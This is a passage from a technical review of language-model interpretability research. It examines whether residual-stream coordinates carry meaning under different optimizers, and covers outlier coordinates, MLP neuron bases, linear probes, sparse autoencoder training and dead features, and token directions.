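### When the gap appears, and what might cause it

De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed to find out when the gap arises. They did this at 29 points during training, for five model sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. The average gap was 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero. By the end of training it was 0.014, and it had grown at all five sizes.

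In the four larger sizes, the native and rotated scores both peaked within the first 2,000 steps and then fell, while the gap between them slowly grew, so the gap did not simply follow the overall match between the models. The largest increase in the gap came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens.

Kaul and colleagues' ablation used about 5 billion tokens per model, and He and colleagues' comparison of AdamW and SOAP used about 12 billion. If the effect develops as late in other models as in Pythia, runs this short would miss most of it, even where large outliers have already formed. The two Outlier-Safe models trained on a trillion tokens each are much better suited to testing whether the effect differs between optimizers.

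The researchers name Adam as one possible source of the gap, but they did not vary the optimizer, so their results cannot separate it from other causes. The gap's growth during training is consistent with Adam being the cause, but it would be equally consistent with per-coordinate norm gains, which start out equal and are normally present in standard models of these kinds. The gap should vanish under fully equivariant training on a rotation-invariant architecture, but nobody has measured it in such a model.

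### Earlier rotation tests in image networks

Computer vision researchers used rotation tests before language researchers did. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) adapted a 2017 experiment that had found single units easier to interpret than random combinations of units. They suspected that this advantage comes from the activation function, the nonlinear function the network applies to each unit.

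A program measured each unit's interpretability. It marked the image regions where the unit was most active and compared them with regions that people had labelled with a color, texture, object or scene. If the overlap with any concept exceeded 4%, the unit counted as interpretable.

The comparison covered three image classifiers. A standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU (replacing negative numbers with zero) to its residual stream after every block, lost interpretable units as the researchers rotated its axes. A modified ResNet-50 without that ReLU lost none, and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at this point, gained some.

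Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 using SGD with momentum. That optimizer is rotation-equivariant, so the result is roughly what the symmetry argument predicts, though not exactly, because batch normalization still rescales each channel separately. They did not train any version of the modified network with Adam, so the experiment cannot show whether Adam would have given the coordinates meaning.

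The researchers used pretrained weights for the other two networks and did not report the optimizer. ConvNeXt's developers trained it with AdamW, so its result is some evidence against the idea that Adam gives single coordinates meaning. However, few units in either network without the final ReLU passed the test. Counting the units that pass could also miss differences as small as those in the language models, because a unit's overlap with a concept can change without crossing the threshold.

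### Do outlier coordinates have a function?

The matching scores average over many columns, so they reveal little about the few outlier coordinates, which are the subject of a separate dispute. Kaul and colleagues regard these coordinates as meaningless artefacts of the optimizer. They already assume this in their simple model of a residual vector, where they call only the Gaussian part "informative".

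Other researchers have found a function for the outliers, usually involving word frequency. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that, in the older models BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the outlier coordinates on a token correlates with how often that token occurs in the training text. When the researchers changed how a smaller BERT model splits text into tokens, removing its outliers did much less damage. But the change also made the model worse, so it may have had less performance to lose.

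*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines outlier coordinates in the last layer of many newer language models. Deleting just a few of them clearly hurt the models. The study concludes that these coordinates serve to raise the probability of common tokens, which is a sensible default because a few tokens make up a large part of any text.

A GPT-2-scale model with 768 residual coordinates had no bias term in its unembedding matrix, so it had to represent overall token frequencies in some other way. After 600 training steps, coordinate 275 encoded much of this information. A final vector pointing entirely in this coordinate's negative direction produced roughly the token frequencies of the training text. An MLP neuron that responds to ambiguous contexts can therefore push the coordinate further down, which shifts the prediction towards common tokens, while a neuron that detects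 a specific fact can push it up.

The best vector for predicting overall token frequencies had about half its magnitude in coordinate 275 and a quarter each in coordinates 360 and 573. It gave a loss of 7.73, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess and 7.66 for the exact frequencies. The three coordinates also differed somewhat in content, with coordinate 360 favoring tokens that begin a document and coordinate 573 favoring tokens that continue a word.

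This development began by chance, with the random initialization of the embedding for "the", a token that made up 3.4% of the training text. The embedding's most extreme entry was −3.72, at coordinate 275. The first update lowered the unembedding weights at this coordinate for tokens that often follow "the", many of which were common, and raised them for most others. On the second step, the MLP layers pushed coordinate 275 further down for 98% of inputs, which reinforced the pattern.

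The accident explains which coordinate has the role, but not why so few coordinates share it. An entry of −3.72 in a Gaussian vector with 768 entries holds only about 2% of the squared length, so coordinate 275 is a minor part of the average embedding's direction. An equivariant optimizer would strengthen that direction as a whole, so something that depends on the axes must have concentrated the role in a few coordinates. Adam is a likely candidate here too, because the code for this run, modded-nanogpt, normally uses Adam for the embedding and unembedding matrices and Muon for the hidden ones.

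Both sides of the dispute can be right, because a direction that stores token frequencies is useful to a language model even if it does not lie along an axis.

Deleting an outlier coordinate does not by itself show how much information it carries, because most of the damage can come from losing a constant offset, as it did in the 2026 experiment with 1.3-billion-parameter models. The coordinate in the GPT-2-scale run seems to be different, because its value varies from token to token with how certain the prediction is.

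In a model trained with Adam, a researcher may be able to find the frequency direction from the outliers, just by sorting the coordinates by size. In a model without outliers, the researcher would have to find it another way, for example by computing the average activation vector.

### Why MLP neurons keep their axes

The nonlinearity ties an MLP to the axes of its neurons. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No choice of weights in the next matrix can correct this difference for all inputs.

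Godfrey and colleagues worked out exactly which changes of coordinates a nonlinearity σ allows. They looked for invertible matrices A that have a partner B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every input z.

If B exists, the next layer can undo the change by multiplying its weights by B⁻¹. When σ is the identity, as in a residual stream without normalization, A can be any invertible matrix. For ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, A can only reorder them. In both cases, A cannot be a rotation that mixes two neurons.

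An equivariant optimizer cannot remove this dependence. Muon's update rotates with the gradient matrix, even when the rotation mixes MLP neurons, but rotating the neurons changes the loss. The symmetry argument requires a loss that rotation leaves unchanged, so it fails for MLP neurons with any optimizer.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, confirmed that the axes matter in a small image network trained with SGD. They rotated the inputs to the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all later layers. They then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. Since SGD is equivariant, the importance of the axes in this network must come from its architecture, mainly the nonlinearity.

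Different training runs may still find different neurons. In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained pairs of image networks from different random starts and looked for the best one-to-one matching between their neurons. The correlation between matched neurons stayed almost constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs. In two other types of network, agreement rose considerably when both members of a pair shared frozen early blocks.

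A network can therefore depend on the axes of its MLP neurons even if those axes differ in another network. Language models don't need the axes of their residual coordinates, but response patterns along those axes are slightly similar across models.

### How much MLP neurons explain

Axes that matter to the network can still be hard for a person to interpret. Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This is the main reason researchers have turned to learned dictionaries such as SAEs. Work from 2026 suggests they may have given up on neurons too early.

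*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behavior. The main task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". The researchers ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced each of the others with its average value. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

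Circuits made of MLP neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the same layers' MLP outputs, which are what each layer writes to the residual stream, taken one residual coordinate at a time. This is the most informative comparison for the choice of basis. Arora and colleagues think the neuron circuits are smaller because the nonlinearity gives the neurons a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. Each layer of the model has about 3.5 times as many neurons as residual coordinates, which allows a finer selection, but this difference seems too small to explain a factor of 100.

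Native residual coordinates have a small advantage, but they were still a poor basis for finding compact circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained in the standard way.

The same method found neurons for intermediate steps of reasoning. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, 257 neurons had a large effect on the answer. The researchers selected 23 with particularly clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, rescaling the neurons changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their descriptions. Weakening the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

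Some features in learned dictionaries also closely match single neurons. A transcoder is a wide network that imitates an MLP layer but uses only a few of its own hidden features at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single MLP neuron.

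In the later layers of Gemma 3, neuron features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The directions that a neuron reads and writes don't align with the axes of the residual stream, so the transcoders must have learned them from what the MLP computes rather than from the residual coordinates.

Neuron features were also the most reproducible part of the dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds and looked for features that appeared in both. Neuron features made up 78% of the shared features in the narrowest pair, with about 32,000 features each, and 48% in the widest, with a million each. The neuron features alone matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input about as well as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining features hardly matched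 it.

Neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but across the full range of activations, neurons were more polysemantic. Neuron features were rare in early layers of most models. Transcoders were far better at representing specific word pairs. For 76% of the pairs tested, a transcoder feature responded to the pair in the text that activated it most, while neurons in models with ordinary MLPs did so for almost none.

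### What a change of optimizer might do to neurons

None of this work compares optimizers, and no published study appears to have tested whether MLP neurons are easier or harder to interpret in models trained with Muon than in models trained with Adam. Ruan and colleagues come closest, but they compare how robust and transferable the learned features are, not what single neurons respond to.

The optimizer could still affect what neurons respond to, even though it cannot remove their axes. Muon's updates differ in size between neurons, which NorMuon was designed to correct, while Adam tends to even out such differences. Plain Muon might therefore leave some neurons underused or let others become more specialized, and there is no theoretical reason to expect one outcome over the other. The Outlier-Safe checkpoints would allow a first comparison, although their Adam and Muon models trained on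 a trillion tokens also differ in architecture.

### From neurons to residual coordinates

MLP neurons may also be the source of the weak meaning in residual coordinates. The conjecture, which de Varda and colleagues offer as a possible explanation, starts from the output weights of the MLP. If neuron k has activation hₖ, the layer adds

Σₖ Wⱼₖ hₖ

to residual coordinate j. With thousands of neurons and output weights of similar size, this sum is a mixture with no clear character. But if a few weights are much larger than the rest, the coordinate will respond to roughly the same things as the corresponding neurons. If similar neurons also occur in separately trained models, similar residual coordinates will too.

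Adam is relevant here because it gives each weight Wⱼₖ its own step size. An equivariant optimizer would not favor connecting a neuron to a single residual coordinate over a direction that mixes many.

The weights would have to be very unequal. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons that vary independently and by the same amount, and all but one have output weights of size 1 into some coordinate. For the sum to correlate with the remaining neuron at 0.1, that neuron needs a weight of about 6, and for a correlation of 0.3 it needs about 17. Contributions from other layers would lower these correlations. But the measured gaps are only a few hundredths, so modestly unequal weights in some coordinates might be enough.

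It is unclear whether Adam produces strongly unequal weights. Its first step changes all the weights by nearly the same amount, which works against inequality. Later, the weights whose gradients keep the same sign move furthest, and these could be few or many. In the GPT-2-scale run, two neurons in the last MLP wrote mainly to a few coordinates, especially coordinate 275. So strongly unequal weights can occur, but coordinate 275 is an outlier and may not be typical of the other 767.

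Two other findings complicate the conjecture. It requires some agreement between the neurons of separately trained language models, but Brown and colleagues found little in image networks. De Varda and colleagues, however, point to recent theoretical work that predicts such agreement for networks trained on the same hard tasks. The second finding is that the gap also appears in Mamba, which De Varda and colleagues tested and whose blocks have no separate MLP. Those blocks do contain hidden units with their own nonlinearities and an output matrix, so a broader version of the conjecture could cover them.

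A first test of the conjecture would use only the public weights of an Adam-trained model and the full Outlier-Safe model, without running either. If the conjecture is right, the Adam-trained model's output weights should have higher kurtosis along the native residual coordinates than after a random rotation of those coordinates. In the Outlier-Safe model, the two values should be almost equal.

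## Whether probes and sparse autoencoders are indifferent to the basis

Researchers who study the residual stream now mostly use linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which can read any direction, instead of examining single coordinates. If these tools work equally well in every basis, losing the weak meaning of single coordinates may matter very little. Most of them do in theory, but some common ways of training them and preparing their data make their results depend on the basis.

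### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a score w · x + b from an activation vector x. Suppose we rotate every activation to Qx and replace the weights w with Qw. The score is then

(Qw) · (Qx) + b = wᵀQᵀQx + b = w · x + b,

so every probe has an exact counterpart on the rotated activations. Researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small. The squared (L2) penalty λ‖w‖² is the same for both probes because rotation preserves length. The best probe therefore rotates with the data and makes the same prediction for every text. For least-squares and logistic probes, the L2-penalized loss has a single minimum, so any optimizer that reaches it gives the same result. A probe trained with Adam and stopped early can still depend on the basis.

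The L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, does depend on the axes. In 1,280 dimensions, a weight vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along a coordinate axis, but about 29 if it points in a random direction. An L1 probe therefore favors properties that line up with a few coordinates, so it is useful for detecting alignment with the axes but a poor choice for a basis-free comparison.

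Standardization is easier to overlook. Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation sⱼ before fitting a probe. Without a penalty, this changes nothing, because the weights can compensate. With an L2 penalty, it is equivalent to fitting the original data with the penalty

λ Σⱼ sⱼ²wⱼ²,

which is different for each coordinate. Take the earlier example in which one of 768 coordinates has 50 times the standard deviation of the others. Standardizing the native coordinates brings it down to the same scale as the rest. After a random rotation, the large direction is spread over all the columns, and standardizing them leaves it much larger than any other direction. Standardized probes could therefore score differently on an Adam-trained and a Muon-trained model just because the large direction lies along an axis in one of them. Whitening, which rescales the principal components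 instead of the coordinates, avoids this problem.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the same proof for probes that use a full set of features, and notes that the proof fails for probes limited to a few coordinates. This is why the single-coordinate matching of de Varda and colleagues could detect a difference between native and rotated axes.

### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

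An SAE first encodes an activation x as a long list of mostly zero numbers, z, and then decodes it:

z = f(E(x − b) + c), x̂ = Dz + b.

The function f makes the list sparse, for example with ReLU or by keeping only the k largest numbers (TopK). Each column of D is a dictionary direction, and each entry of z is the strength of one feature. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², sometimes with an added penalty on z.

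If we rotate the activations, we can replace E with EQᵀ, D with QD and b with Qb. The encoder then computes

EQᵀ(Qx − Qb) + c = E(x − b) + c,

so every feature has the same strength on every token as before. The reconstruction becomes Qx̂, and the error ‖Qx − Qx̂‖ is unchanged. An L1 penalty causes no problem here because it applies to the feature strengths and not to the residual coordinates. The best dictionaries for the rotated activations are exactly the rotated versions of the best dictionaries for the original ones.

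The features themselves cannot be rotated into each other in this way. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* considers a linear autoencoder without sparsity, whose decoder W has orthonormal columns. Replacing W by WQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, gives the same reconstruction, since WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, but every feature changes. Reconstruction alone therefore does not determine the individual features. In an SAE, the sparse function f has to determine them, much as the nonlinearity in an MLP layer ties the layer to its neurons.

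These derivations compare copies of the same activations that differ only by a rotation. A model trained with Muon is not a rotated copy of one trained with Adam, so its features may differ, and a probe may separate two classes by a wider or narrower margin. The derivations show only that the axes' loss of meaning does not itself put probes and sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

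An SAE's loss has many local minima, so the solution depends on the starting weights and the optimizer. The optimizer is usually Adam, which *ContextBench* (2025) lists for two widely used public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Adam is not rotation-equivariant, so the training run depends on the basis even though the loss does not.

A smaller learning rate would probably not remove this dependence. Singh fitted low-rank matrices to four hyperspectral scenes, which are images with many color bands, and measured how far Adam's solutions were from those of gradient descent. As the learning rate fell, this distance leveled off at hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates. These models have two weight matrices, like an SAE, but no sparse function between them, so the result is only suggestive for SAE training.

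It is unknown how much the basis matters for a real SAE, and any effect would have to be distinguished from the large differences that random initialization already causes. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Two dictionaries trained on native and rotated activations would therefore differ a great deal even if the basis had no effect.

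A clean test would repeat Singh's twin experiment on an SAE, rotating the starting weights together with the activations. If the two SAEs diverged more under Adam than the control pair did, the excess would measure the effect of the basis. No published study appears to have done this.

Two experiments show that an equivariant optimizer can train this kind of tool in place of Adam, at least at small scale, though neither used a standard SAE. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) trained a related type of autoencoder on activations from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters using Muon, which sometimes converged up to five times faster than Adam. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026), Adam reached a loss nearly 50% lower than SGD's at the highest learning rate tested, but the two optimizers produced features of similar quality.

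### Outliers and dead features

Large activations can damage an SAE before training begins. A dead feature never activates on any input. It takes up space in the dictionary and receives no gradient, so it cannot easily recover. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different models and found that almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

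They traced much of this difference to the average activation μ. At the start of training, the biases are zero, and feature i with encoder weights wᵢ receives

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ).

Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one coordinate is always close to 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts at −10, and the other coordinates cannot raise it above zero. If the weight is +0.01 instead, the feature is active on every token. In a TopK SAE, features with such positive weights also fill all the available places, so many other features die even though their pre-activations are positive.

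Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where σ lists the standard deviations of the coordinates. If the encoder weights are random and the activations are not too heavy-tailed, the expected share of features that never rise above zero is

Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and C is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 inputs. At γ = 5, this gives about 20%. In a TopK SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 features, a similar formula predicts that about 94% never reach the top 64.

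The researchers then measured γ and early feature death in 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 for features that never reached the top k and 0.82 for those that never rose above zero. In synthetic data, raising γ increased the number of dead features, so the relationship is causal there.

Training repairs the damage only slowly when γ is high. A feature that is always below zero can recover only if the bias b learns to subtract the average. But the active features learn the average faster than the bias does, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

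The fix is to start b at the average activation or at the geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. In the protein model ESM3, this reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 83% to almost zero. A centered dictionary of 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentered dictionary four times the size. In the genomic model Evo1, however, 58% of features were still dead after training. Four of its 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, which left few features able to enter the top k. Whitening the principal components fixed the problem there.

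### What a new optimizer could change

γ does not depend on the axes, although Simon and colleagues call the cause "dimension-level" outliers. Rotation preserves both the length of μ and ‖σ‖, because ‖σ‖² is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which equals the average squared distance of the activations from μ. This is slightly inexact for real models, where the researchers first normalized each token with LayerNorm. Kurtosis and γ therefore measure different things. The earlier example vector, with one coordinate at 30 and 999 standard Gaussian ones, has a kurtosis of about 225 but a γ of 30/√999, or about 0.95. At that level, the formula predicts almost no features that are always below zero. A random rotation that lowers the kurtosis to 3 leaves γ at 0.95.

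A new optimizer therefore prevents these early deaths only if it lowers γ, the size of the average activation relative to the variation around it. Turning the average away from an axis is not enough. He and colleagues found that SOAP made the vectors of different tokens more similar than AdamW did. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine similarity is γ²/(1 + γ²), so a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to γ = 2. If a shared average explains much of the extra similarity, SOAP raised γ, which is a change in the wrong direction. No published study appears to have compared γ in matched models trained with Adam and with Muon.

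The direction of the offset could still affect how fast dead features recover, because Adam moves each entry of the SAE's bias by roughly the learning rate η per step. Learning an offset of 30 on one coordinate takes about 30/η steps. If the same offset is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, each entry has to move only 0.95, which takes about 1/η steps. Models without outlier coordinates might therefore need less training to revive dead features, even at the same γ. Simon and colleagues did not test this, because their synthetic data always had the offset on one coordinate. The question is unimportant in practice if the bias starts at the average activation.

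The problem may be small for ordinary language models. The researchers could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, and centering made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia. Those models had at most a few hundred million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models with stronger outliers.

### Do SAE directions line up with residual coordinates?

If Adam aligned meaningful features with single coordinates, some of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary directions should lie close to the axes. The 2024 comparison of Adam and SGD on TinyStories included early evidence that learned features line up with the outlier coordinates, but no measurements. No detailed test on the residual stream appears to have followed.

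The closest published test concerns MLP neurons. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE trained on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. A single neuron explained about 4% of the dictionary directions well, and between 2 and 10 neurons explained another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. Kurtosis nevertheless showed that the neuron axes were privileged. Most dictionary directions can therefore be far from any single axis even when the architecture privileges the axes. A test on residual coordinates should look for small average effects as well as near-perfect matches.

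Such a test could compute the kurtosis of each dictionary direction across the residual coordinates, before and after a random rotation. Higher kurtosis before the rotation could come from the model or the SAE, since Adam might align the dictionary with the axes by itself. Training a second SAE on rotated activations would distinguish these causes. If the model's features lie along its native axes, the second dictionary should line up with those axes after we rotate it back. If the SAE's optimizer caused the alignment, the dictionary should instead line up with the axes it was trained in. Centering the activations first would prevent a large constant offset from pulling dictionary directions toward the outlier coordinates.

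Little alignment between the dictionary directions and the axes would be harder to interpret than strong alignment. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionary directions tend to stay near their random starting points while the loss falls. A dictionary that barely moves would show little alignment even if the model's features were closely aligned with the axes.

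### Models that match up to a rotation

The best evidence that the residual basis is unimportant comes from models that differ only in their random seed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares nine such versions of Pythia-70m, whose residual streams have 512 coordinates. Applying one model's SAE directly to another model gave explained variances between −2.11 and 0.75, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average activation.

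The study then found the rotation R that best aligns the two models' activations. If the rows of A and B are the models' centered activations on the same tokens, R minimizes ‖AR − B‖. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

The study describes these rotations as indistinguishable from random ones, but two of its three tests provide little evidence about whether coordinates have a fixed meaning. The distance between R and the identity was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation, and the eigenvalues of R also looked random. A random reordering of the coordinates would give nearly the same distance and a similar spread of eigenvalues around the unit circle, so these two tests would probably not detect it if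 the two models' coordinates matched one-to-one.

The remaining test rules that possibility out. An exact match would give a distance of zero, but the nearest reordering was 29.6 away from R, about the same distance as for a random rotation. Most coordinates therefore have no close partner in the other model. The test is too coarse to detect a few matching outlier coordinates, which would change the distance by less than 1%, or to contradict the small advantage of native coordinates that de Varda and colleagues measured.

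The axes also change within a single run. An SAE trained on one Pythia-70m run at step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 on the same layer at step 143,000, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. That rotation was about half as far from the identity as the rotations between different seeds. This is one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests that much of what a coordinate represents early in training can move to other coordinates.

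Fine-tuning changes the basis much less. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), SAEs trained on base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked well on the chat versions without rotation. They failed on tokens with unusually long vectors, such as the start-of-text token, and on one Gemma model.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well after a rotation even if individual features have not kept their meaning. In the Pythia comparison, the average correlation between the strengths of the same feature in two models was close to zero before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features exceeded 0.5. In a small transformer trained on bracket sequences, the SAE even reconstructed random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, with explained variances of 0.94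 to 0.98. Much of the successful transfer may therefore come from matching the directions with the most variance. The models appear to share their large-scale geometry up to a rotation, but only some of their features.

### What good SAE scores leave open

If SAEs reliably recovered a model's features, similar results on an Adam-trained and a Muon-trained model would be strong evidence that the two had learned the same things. To test how well the usual scores measure that recovery, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with baselines whose parts were random or nearly random. In the strongest baseline, called "soft-frozen", every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

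| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAE can learn more than the word "random" suggests. A cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to adapt, and the encoder can change completely. Fully frozen dictionaries did worse on reconstruction, with an explained variance of 0.58, and on editing facts, with scores of about 0.6, but they still did well at finding concepts. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

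The researchers also created synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and others rare. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. The researchers present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general.

Nearly random directions can score this well, so equal SAE scores on two models are weak evidence that the models have the same features, and no evidence about whether the residual coordinates carry meaning. Explained variance, the accuracy of a full linear probe and the quality of a Procrustes match stay the same when we rotate the activations, so they can't detect whether a property has spread from one coordinate to several hundred. Detecting that requires a rotation test on a quantity that depends on the axes.

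In principle, the choice of residual basis therefore does not affect what basis-free tools can express. Researchers can test whether a property is linearly readable just as well when the coordinates are arbitrary. But current SAEs do not reliably provide a list of the model's individual features, whether or not the coordinates are arbitrary. If single coordinates sometimes corresponded to real features, they might have offered an independent check on the SAE dictionaries, but the few hundredths of correlation measured so far suggest the check would be weak.

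### Token directions

Some directions in the residual stream have a known role whichever optimizer is used. The unembedding matrix has one row uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary, and the token's score is uₜ · x, where x is the final normalized vector. If a rotation Q is applied to the stream, the rows rotate with it and the score stays the same, because (Quₜ) · (Qx) = uₜ · x. Training determines where these directions point, but we can define them without referring to any coordinate axis.

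*Off-Axis, On Purpose* shows that a network can depend on these directions in a way it doesn't depend on its axes. In 12-layer models with 125 million parameters, the study rotated the vectors that attention heads average over tokens. A rotation of 10 degrees towards the token directions raised the prediction loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector instead of an average, the ratio fell to 1.05. The study concludes that the network keeps its intermediate computations away from the token directions so that averaging does not blur its predictions.

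The same result limits what token directions can explain. The model's final prediction became the top-scoring token only at about layer 9 on average, and what attention wrote to the residual stream was close to perpendicular to the final prediction at every layer. The token directions of two models with different seeds matched after alignment, but their intermediate concepts lay in frames about 90 degrees apart. There are also 50,257 token directions and only 768 dimensions, so the same vector can be described in terms of tokens in many ways.

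Token directions can still help explain the features in an SAE. *VASAE* (2026) anchors dictionary directions to the vocabulary during training, which gives them names. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) used the unembedding to explain features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which are hard to interpret from example texts. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, some of these features raised or lowered the scores of tokens that share a first letter. For one feature, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R.

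Others read from directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, which the researchers found from its smallest singular values. Removing one of these features clearly changed how uncertain the model's predictions were. The change was much smaller when the researchers held the scale of the final normalization fixed, so the feature seems to work by changing the length of the vector being normalized, which rescales all the other directions. An outlier coordinate could have the same effect, but a researcher can use the unembedding to find such a direction whether or not it lies along a coordinate axis.

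### Axes put in on purpose

A developer can also choose the axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* drew a random basis before training and added a loss term that encouraged the residual stream's coordinates in that basis to be uncorrelated in the earlier layers. The model adopted the basis with no drop in quality on later tests. The developer then knows the axes, but they may not be interpretable, since uncorrelated axes need not be meaningful.

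In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) gave a chosen direction a specific function inside attention heads. They added an untrained bias vector to every query, which removed each head's freedom to rotate its queries and keys together. They drew this bias at random for each batch from a distribution with a fixed mean β, and added similar biases to the value vectors.

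For a token with key vector k, the average bias multiplies its attention weight, before normalization, by

exp(k · β).

A head can therefore increase attention to a whole class of tokens, regardless of the query, by aligning their keys with β. Since k = W_K x, the exponent equals x · (W_Kᵀβ), so W_Kᵀβ is the direction in the residual stream that the head amplifies. This direction rotates with the stream, and a researcher can compute it from the weights in any basis.

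Silverstein and colleagues added a query bias to GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and trained them using AdamW, SOAP, SGD with momentum and a physics-inspired method called Energy Conserving Descent (ECD). The change brought ECD close to SOAP's performance. ECD-trained models also consistently used the query bias to amplify meaningful classes of tokens. Across all four optimizers, models that used the bias this way tended to do better on tests of logical reasoning.

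## What else changes in representations trained with Muon

Rotating the residual stream preserves all distances between activations, so a tool that can read any direction works just as well afterward. Training with a different optimizer changes more than the rotation. Models trained with Muon tend to spread their activations over more directions than models trained with Adam, and the choice of optimizer can also change which of two features a network relies on. Basis-free tools can detect both differences.

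### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of activations really uses. Put the activations of many tokens into the rows of a matrix Z with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The share of the total squared size that lies along direction i is

qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²,

and the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. It falls to about 2.6 if the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and to 1.2 if they are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The ordinary rank is 4 in all three cases. Rotating the stream leaves the singular values unchanged, so effective rank does not depend on the axes.

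Ruan and colleagues compared optimizers on GPT-2-style models trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and on two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-S. They kept the architecture, data and training budget the same and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it trains such models poorly. The table shows layer averages for the three transformers.

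| Model | Optimizer | Effective rank | Share in the top 10 directions |
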